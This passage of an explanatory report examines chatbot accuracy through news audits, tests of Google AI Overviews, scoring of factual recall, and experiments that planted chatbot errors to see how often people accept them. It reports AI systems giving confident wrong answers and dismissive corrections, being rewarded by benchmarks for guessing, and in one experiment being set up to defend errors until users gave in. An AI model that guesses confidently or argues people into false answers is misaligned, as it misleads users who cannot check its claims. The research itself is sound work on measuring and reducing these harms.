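Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its replies, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suggests the wording of the questions may have caused this, because each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have complied by mentioning NPR in its text. Few ordinary users type such a request, so Gemini's sourcing may be better in everyday use. However, the assistants also had an advantage in the study, because broadcasters that normally block them from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

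The results depended at least as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of replies to a question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of replies to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same chatbots would have had a much lower rate of significant issues on a set of 30 questions like the World Cup one.

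The results probably also depended on who graded the replies. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that the German broadcaster found significant issues in 53% of the replies it reviewed, while the BBC's figure was 37%. Both asked the same core questions in English, although the BBC's figure also includes some questions of its own. Stricter reviewers could explain the gap, but so could chance or differences in what each broadcaster had published. No replies were graded at both organisations, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for readers and some Canadian ones are suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fair, but reviewers could still be hard on all four. Each broadcaster's project team did check that there was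 clear evidence for every significant issue.

The BBC had run a first round in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend. The share of replies with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the rounds also differed. The organisers had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The second round also used free versions, while the first had used paid versions of three of the four assistants, a change that would tend to increase the share with issues.

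Accuracy improved much less than the headline figure did. The share of replies with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that chance could produce in samples of this size. Gemini improved most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. ChatGPT's result isn't surprising, because it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The study describes models that are now at least 18 months old. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series of audits that may fill the gap. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the replies to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the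 core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Daily repetition also shows that a chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a single round would miss.

### Right answers that the sources don't support

Two large audits in 2026 tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did one of them for the New York Times. It searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports the results for 4,326 searches. Overviews were right 85% of the time when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model and 91%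 on Gemini 3.

Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported every claim in each overview, and found that Google's summaries had become harder to verify even as they became more accurate. The sources failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Together, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

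A chatbot's answer can match its cited source and still be wrong because the source is wrong, or it can be right but link to an irrelevant page. A user who doesn't already know the answer can only check whether the cited source supports it. If the linked page doesn't address her question, she can't tell whether the answer is false or just badly sourced. She might reject a correct answer, or decide that opening links is a waste of time and stop doing it.

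The second audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), collected overviews for 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims, compared with about a third of claims in Oumi's audit. For popular searches, 11% is the better estimate. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a trending topic has plenty of recent coverage to cite and an obscure SimpleQA question may have almost none. Oumi also compared each claim only with the passage that Google's link highlighted, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was further down the page. It graded the claims with its own product, whose accuracy staff had checked by hand on only a small sample, in one case 25 overviews.

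Chandler calculates that a 9% error rate would mean about 616 million inaccurate overviews a day, if Google handles 5 trillion searches a year and shows an overview for half of them. This assumes that people's ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA, which is unlikely. Google made a similar objection to Oumi's results, saying that the questions don't represent real searches and that some of the official answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's corrected version of the test. This addresses the wrong answers but not the difference from real searches, because the corrected version uses a selection of the same questions. Any daily total is a guess, because nobody has published an error rate for a random sample of real Google searches.

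The AI summaries above search results may also be less reliable than chatbots on the same questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote 30 questions that treated false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia as true. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the summaries did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the error (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

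Also in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and other false claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction. The two results are compatible because the auditors chose different falsehoods, and a good score on one kind of misinformation may not carry over to another.

### Wrong answers and refusals

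A chatbot that doesn't have the answer can give a wrong one or decline to answer. An audit that reports only the share of right answers scores both the same, although a refusal doesn't mislead the user. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields including law, health, business and software, counts wrong answers and refusals separately. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing.

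The best model in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it gave an answer, it was therefore wrong roughly one time in eight. The questions are difficult and specialized, so 12% is a poor estimate of how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in ordinary use. The test also measures recall, so a chatbot that looks up the answer may do better.

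Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21), which means that it gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 57% of all its answers are false. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines most of the others.

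Factual recall has improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. An earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 got 67% right, which implies that it got 24% wrong, twice the figure for its successor. A revision in October 2026 made the test harder by removing questions that models had already mastered, which lowered most models' scores.

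On news questions, refusals have almost disappeared. In the EBU study, the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they began searching the web. Over the same period, their rate of false information nearly doubled. Fewer refusals could explain much of that increase even if the chatbots had not become less accurate. If a chatbot that used to decline 31 questions in 100 now answers them and gets half of those wrong, it gives about 15 more false answers without doing any worse on the other 69.

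The broadcasters' journalists also thought the assistants expressed too little doubt in their answers. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini gave an explanation instead of "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". When Portugal's RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that science-fiction films might be to blame. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station on a mission planned to last eight days. This reply could make a user doubt a correct memory. The study didn't measure how people react to such confidence, but in a BBC survey published alongside it, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

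### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation for confident wrong answers. It argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing.

Factual errors start when a model learns to predict the next word. Large models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong, because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. They also rarely get very common facts wrong, such as the capital of France. But no pattern links a private person's birthday to anything else. If the birthday never appears in the training text, the model has learned only the format of a date, so it completes the sentence with a plausible one.

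Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a proof of this. They compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. If a model can't tell valid statements from false ones, it will also write false ones, and its error rate in writing will be at least about twice its error rate in sorting. No sorter can pick out a birthday it has never seen from the 364 wrong dates. In a simplified setting, this leads to a rule about facts that have no pattern:

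*hallucination rate ≳ share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text*

The sign means "at least roughly". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many similar facts the text left out. The result holds even if everything in the training text is true, but it applies only to the first stage of training. Developers can later teach a model to say that it doesn't know.

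Most tests discourage chatbots from saying "I don't know", because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines whenever it doesn't know and scores 600. The other always guesses and scores 640, so it ranks higher despite giving 360 false answers. Developers use such scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release, so they favour models that guess.

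OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example, using the results of two of its smaller models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is still far from cautious enough, because more than half of the answers it does give are wrong.

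Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine.

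Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can decline more often when the penalty for errors is higher. They tried this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which would count against a model on most leaderboards. When the question stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score.

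The theory explains invented details better than it explains some of the errors in the EBU study. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited made clear that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. That mistake looks more like misreading than guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and a company that sells chatbots has an interest in describing hallucination as a fixable problem of incentives. Their employer doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct, but it is still unclear how many of the errors people encounter come from guessing.

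### What developers have changed

Some developers now train their models to decline to answer more often. Signs of this include the 52% refusal rate of GPT-5-thinking-mini, compared with 1% for o4-mini, and the 4% hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models. OpenAI also points to its written rules for model behaviour, under which models should express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong.

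Test makers have also changed some incentives. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. Its version of a legal-work test now gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. These are still exceptions. The vast majority of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed for their 2026 paper marked answers simply as right or wrong.

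It is hard to say how much of the recent improvement comes from better incentives. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers rose by 12 percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell by 12, so the gain could have come entirely from the model knowing more. Companies have also reached similar scores in different ways. When the test launched in 2025, Anthropic's model did well because it hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did so more by answering more questions correctly.

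Web search reduces the need to guess, and OpenAI notes that some models score close to 100% on simple factual tests. But search can't find unpublished facts, and it introduces errors from the pages it finds. It also gives a chatbot material for an answer to nearly every question, which may be why refusals fell on news questions while they rose on tests of recall.

### Why success on hard tasks is a poor guide

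Whether a language model answers a question correctly depends less on how hard the question seems to a person than on whether the model can work out the answer or has seen it often enough in training. With people, difficulty is a reasonable guide to reliability, and someone who can solve a graduate physics problem will probably also give the right date for her own thesis. A model may solve the physics problem by applying rules that appear in thousands of textbooks, but it can't work out the title of a little-known thesis from a rule. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different answers, all wrong. Invented legal citations, which have embarrassed many lawyers, fit the same pattern, because citations have a very regular format but the name and number of a minor case are one-off details.

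Even easy questions can get flawed answers. In the EBU study, 14% of replies to "Where is Elon Musk from?" had a significant issue other than sourcing. A model's reliability also varies by subject, and Artificial Analysis advises people who need accurate knowledge to choose a model by its results in their field rather than its overall ranking.

This unevenness makes it hard for users to learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. The answers they can easily judge tend to be about things they already know, and much of that is common knowledge, where models make the fewest mistakes. A user who sees a chatbot get 20 capital cities right might reasonably conclude that it is good at facts, even though she has learned almost nothing about its chance of being right on the opening hours of a village museum or the birthday of a minor official.

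## Experiments in which the AI is made to give wrong answers

Researchers plant errors in a chatbot's replies to count how many wrong answers people accept. Audits and surveys can't provide this count, because audits measure how often chatbots are wrong and surveys record how often people say they check. In the experiments, participants get questions with known answers and a chatbot whose replies the researchers control, and some of those replies are made wrong. A participant who submits the chatbot's wrong answer has accepted an error. Many of these experiments also randomly assign some people to work without the chatbot, and their scores show how many mistakes the others would have made anyway.

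The researchers also decide how many replies are wrong, so someone who accepts eight out of ten planted errors might catch a larger or smaller share of the errors a chatbot makes on its own.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. They used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because people may already know the originals.

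Puzzles like this are a good test of error detection because anyone can check an answer with simple arithmetic. A participant who accepts "10 cents" didn't need specialist knowledge or a search engine to catch the error.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared on the same page as each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

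In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The others could choose whether to consult it, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the team had not known how often people would consult it.

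People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures for people with the chatbot include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

Many participants who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have written 10 cents anyway. It was the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 79.8% is therefore the wide count of over-reliance. The strict count, which covers only the errors that the AI caused, can be estimated from the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all puzzles with wrong advice, but participants had opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat has no effect, accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they did open it. The second experiment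 supports this assumption, because people who rarely or never opened the chat did about as well as people without one. So out of every 100 wrong answers that participants got from the chatbot, they accepted about 80, and about 27 of those were mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

By the broader count, participants failed to catch about 80% of the errors they were shown, in puzzles where a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

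Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 among those working alone. Some of the increase was justified, because the chatbot's mix of right and wrong advice raised average accuracy by about five points, but confidence rose by nearly 12. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

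### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people defer more when they are in a hurry. Of its 485 participants, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the comparison. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Participants under time pressure opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those with unlimited time, and accepted its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% against 74.6%). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when its answer was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Their protection against the effects of time pressure therefore depended mostly on the chatbot being right, and when it was wrong they did worse than people who rushed through a puzzle without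 it.

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 people online and offered about half of them 20 cents for each right answer, plus a chance in a $20 lottery. These participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got no pay for accuracy and no feedback.

| | No accuracy pay or feedback | Accuracy pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
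| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants rejected wrong advice more than twice as often when they were given pay and feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not more suspicious of all advice. This shows that participants in the other experiments accepted at least some of the errors through lack of effort rather than ability.

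Even so, the motivated participants accepted 58% of the wrong answers they asked for. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points from the 64.2% they scored alone, compared with a drop of about 12 points for the unmotivated group. People who think harder solve more puzzles without help, so wrong advice can replace more correct answers.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. It is also unclear what people learned from the feedback. Someone who is told that her obvious answer was wrong may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable, or that the puzzles are trick questions that all need more thought. The large improvement on the puzzle without a chatbot suggests that much of the gain came from extra thinking. Outside a laboratory, chatbot users seldom find out immediately whether each answer was right.

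### Who follows wrong advice

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of accepting errors. In Study 1, people whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer when they consulted the chatbot, and they also consulted it more often. Study 2 found the same tendency.

Pyae's survey found almost no correlation between trust and double-checking, which seems to conflict with this result. But Pyae recorded what people said they did with answers in general, while Shaw and Nave recorded what participants did with particular wrong answers. A trusting user may double-check as often as anyone else but be quicker to decide that the answer looks fine. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. Some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and noticed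 no errors.

People with higher scores on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice in Study 1, but not in Study 2. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less in Study 1 and solved more of the puzzles on which it was wrong. But they weren't reliably better at rejecting its errors once they had opened the chat, so their advantage may have come largely from not consulting it.

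### Film questions and "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. Unlike the answer to a puzzle, a fact such as what pet a cartoon character has can't be worked out, so someone who doesn't know it should say so.

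Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers looked for details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would have to guess. One question was about Asenath's pet in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. She has a cat, but answers from Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiment, had included a monkey, a falcon and a dove. Better-known models were often right about five of the six questions when the researchers tried them in July 2026, so the experiments do not show how current chatbots perform on film trivia.

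Participants in Study 1a could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond about a tenth of the time. From Study 1b onwards, participants saw one of three stored replies instead. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for declining. The table shows the shares of all questions that people declined or answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues reported accuracy only from Study 2 onwards.

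| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, people almost stopped answering "I don't know." They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they had or would have reached.

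The groups with no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, about as well as someone who copied every reply. Not all of the 18 stored replies, three for each question, were wrong under the researchers' own marking scheme. One gave the colour of a turtle as green, which counts as correct. Another described a football kit as white with blue trim, where "white" is an accepted answer. Copying everything would therefore have earned about 6%, or up to 11% if the football kit reply counted.

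Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people with no AI and 75.9 among people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the groups with money at stake but understates the difference between the other two, where confidence was about two and a half times as high with the AI. People working alone got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the AI got 10% right, although their confidence averaged about 76%.

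Fewer people declined to answer in Study 2 than in the other experiments, possibly because being asked how confident they were encouraged them to guess. Study 3 dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the payment rule every time. The money then had a clearer effect. With AI available, it raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8% and reduced the number on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

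Under the payment rule, a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 3, people without AI would have lost about 3 cents each over the six questions. People with AI would have lost about 36 cents each, all of which they could have avoided by typing "I don't know" for every question.

In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared beside each question without people asking for it, much as an AI summary appears above search results. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake, and from 39% to 7% with it, almost exactly as in Study 3. This suggests that seeing a plausible answer is enough to make people give up on "I don't know", even when they haven't chosen to consult the AI. The result matters for the millions of people who read AI summaries without opening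 a chatbot.

### Signs of over-reliance on screen

A final answer can show that someone accepted an error, but it reveals little about how that happened. In the experiment with 77 people described earlier, Liu and colleagues recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste while participants worked with a chatbot that made planted errors. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. In another, they summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 false details. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that could give up to 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices.

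The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar ones. They compared these groups with how many planted errors ended up in people's work or, for the survival task, with how much worse people ranked the items when they had the chatbot.

Heavy copying was one mark of over-reliance. On the trip task, people who accepted many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. People who accepted few errors pasted one to three times and often edited the result. On the survival task, some over-reliant participants went back to the chatbot for each item they placed, switching windows three or four times in 10 seconds. More careful participants read its reply once and then ranked the items themselves.

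People who accepted few errors often scrolled slowly through the task or the article before asking the chatbot for help. One described having "a rough outline in my mind" beforehand, which gives a user something to compare the reply with.

Nine participants in the over-reliant group had doubts about the chatbot's answers on the survival task. They paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a question to it, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me". These users had partly detected the error but relied on the chatbot to resolve their doubts, which shows that people can notice something odd in an answer and still accept it. The researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors and justify them, whereas real chatbots often back down when users object.

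These patterns don't prove that copying or switching windows causes people to accept errors. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough to require the chatbot's help, and participants were told to use it and had 15 minutes for each task, so pasting a paragraph may have been a reasonable way to finish on time. Some of the patterns also come from very few people. The group that kept switching windows had only seven. The patterns are more useful as leads for designers of warning systems than as a test for identifying an over-reliant user.

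### Is it sensible to defer?

Participants had some reason to follow the chatbot, since many would have known from experience that chatbots are usually right, and nobody had told them that this one was rigged. A person who always follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will accept all its errors and still do better than most people who work alone. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal where the AI is the better judge.

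Their first experiment makes it possible to estimate how good a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. If it is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, people with access solve 71.0% of that share and 31.5% of the rest. They match the 45.8% that people solve alone when

*a = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36%*

A chatbot that is right more than about 36% of the time therefore raises average accuracy, as long as people keep using it in the same way. The one in Study 1 was rigged to be wrong about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. Someone who copied its every answer would have solved about 50%, slightly more than people working alone.

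If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and participants behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 67%, compared with 90% if they copied every chatbot answer. Nearly all of that difference would come from under-reliance, because participants did not open the chat for almost half of the puzzles.

People's behaviour would probably change as the chatbot improved. They might consult it more and check it less, so that its rare errors did more damage. But even if wrong advice misled every participant on every puzzle, and right advice still produced 71.0% accuracy, access to the chatbot would match the 45.8% accuracy achieved without it as long as the chatbot was right about 65% of the time (45.8 / 71.0). Chatbots do better than that on many kinds of question.

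The break-even point depends much more on how well people would do without the chatbot. For the group in Study 3 with pay and feedback, the same formula gives (64.2 − 45.5) / (81.0 − 45.5), or about 53%. This is rough, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but it fits the overall result. With a chatbot that was right about half the time, these participants solved 63.3% of the puzzles, no better than they did without it. The break-even point is higher still for an expert. In an invented example, a pharmacist answers 95% of questions about doses correctly by herself, 98% with right advice and 70% with wrong advice. The chatbot has to be right on 89% of her questions before it helps her.

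An average also gives every error the same weight. A chatbot that corrects ten small mistakes and introduces one dangerous one improves the score, even though it may leave the user worse off.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, the disappearance of "I don't know" can't be explained as sensible deference to a reliable tool. But whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person knows at the time, and participants had no way to tell that the AI was failing. Those playing for money in Study 2 were 73.5% confident in their answers. If they believed that, they were right to answer, because the scoring rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct was better than even. Their mistake was trusting the AI to identify details such as what was on the bow of a cartoon pirate ship.

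That belief is hard to correct without feedback, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers warned students that the adviser might not always be correct.

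Students became warier of a bad adviser when they learned the right answer after each discussion. In the first experiment, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them in 95% of the final discussions, while one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them in 61%. When students never learned the right answers, the adviser's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of them if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

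The students felt unsure about those final questions, so they had little to lose by switching. In a later experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, it still talked 48% of students out of the right answer after being wrong four times, and 38% after being right four times, a difference that chance could explain.

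These results weaken the case for deference, though they don't overturn it. Following a usually reliable adviser is sensible if people have reason to think it is reliable on the question at hand. Participants started with high trust and lowered it only when somebody showed them the errors. Most chatbot users have nobody to do that, so even if they are right to defer to a good chatbot, they would probably defer to a bad one too.

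Students did resist some wrong advice, however. On the first question they discussed, which was always one they felt sure about, they changed their minds 84% of the time when the adviser argued against them and was right, and 57% when it was wrong. There was no such difference on the questions they felt least sure about. People can tell good advice from bad to some extent in subjects they know something about, where they need advice least.

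### Planted errors and everyday errors

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time and Marcoccia's nearly always. In the audits described earlier, Google's AI summaries were wrong on about one hard factual question in ten, and about one in five news answers had a significant inaccuracy. Participants without feedback mostly didn't notice how bad the advice was, so a lower error rate might have changed little about how often they accepted wrong answers. It could still have raised acceptance, both because people may trust a chatbot more when it errs less and because of the prevalence effect.

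Other features of the experiments raise the acceptance rate. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so their results measure how well people detect errors by thinking alone. They also chose puzzles with exceptionally tempting wrong answers. A chatbot that says the ball costs 40 cents would fool fewer people. Participants may also have assumed that researchers would not supply a faulty tool.

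The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Being wrong about a film does no harm, and a rational person won't spend two minutes checking an answer worth 10 cents. Low stakes explain why participants didn't verify answers better than they explain why participants didn't say "I don't know", which took no effort and cost nothing. Even these tiny payments made people more careful in both sets of experiments, so acceptance rates from unpaid participants probably overstate how often people accept the AI's answers when they care about being right. Nobody knows how much further the rates would fall if a job or a diagnosis were at stake, because it would be unethical to test this by planting errors in answers given to unsuspecting patients.

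### Surrender or ordinary advice-taking

Shaw and Nave see their results as evidence of a new way of thinking. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition, or System 1, from slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They contrast surrender to this system with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses it for part of a task while still thinking about the whole. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the calculator as an example of offloading, because the user's own reasoning "stays in charge". Shaw adds that human experts know one field, aren't always available, and show signs of doubt that prompt the listener to weigh their advice. A chatbot, Shaw says, is always available and seldom sounds unsure.

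The distinction makes sense, but the experiments don't measure it. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classified the case by what the participant then answered. Across the three experiments, they counted 73.2% of these cases as surrender because the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading because the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the other 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This procedure doesn't record whether participants thought about the puzzle themselves. They are counted as surrendering even if they worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle for a minute and settled on 10 cents before asking the chatbot, which confirmed it. Since people working alone get about half of these puzzles wrong, there may be many such cases, so 73.2% is best read as the share of the chatbot's wrong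 answers that participants accepted.

People normally give other people's advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The researchers find it striking that their own participants did the opposite. But the comparison is uneven, because the older experiments mostly asked for numerical estimates, which a person can adjust by degrees. Participants in those experiments had also usually formed their own estimate first. In the newer study, a film question had no answer partway between a cat and a falcon, and many participants had no answer of their own.

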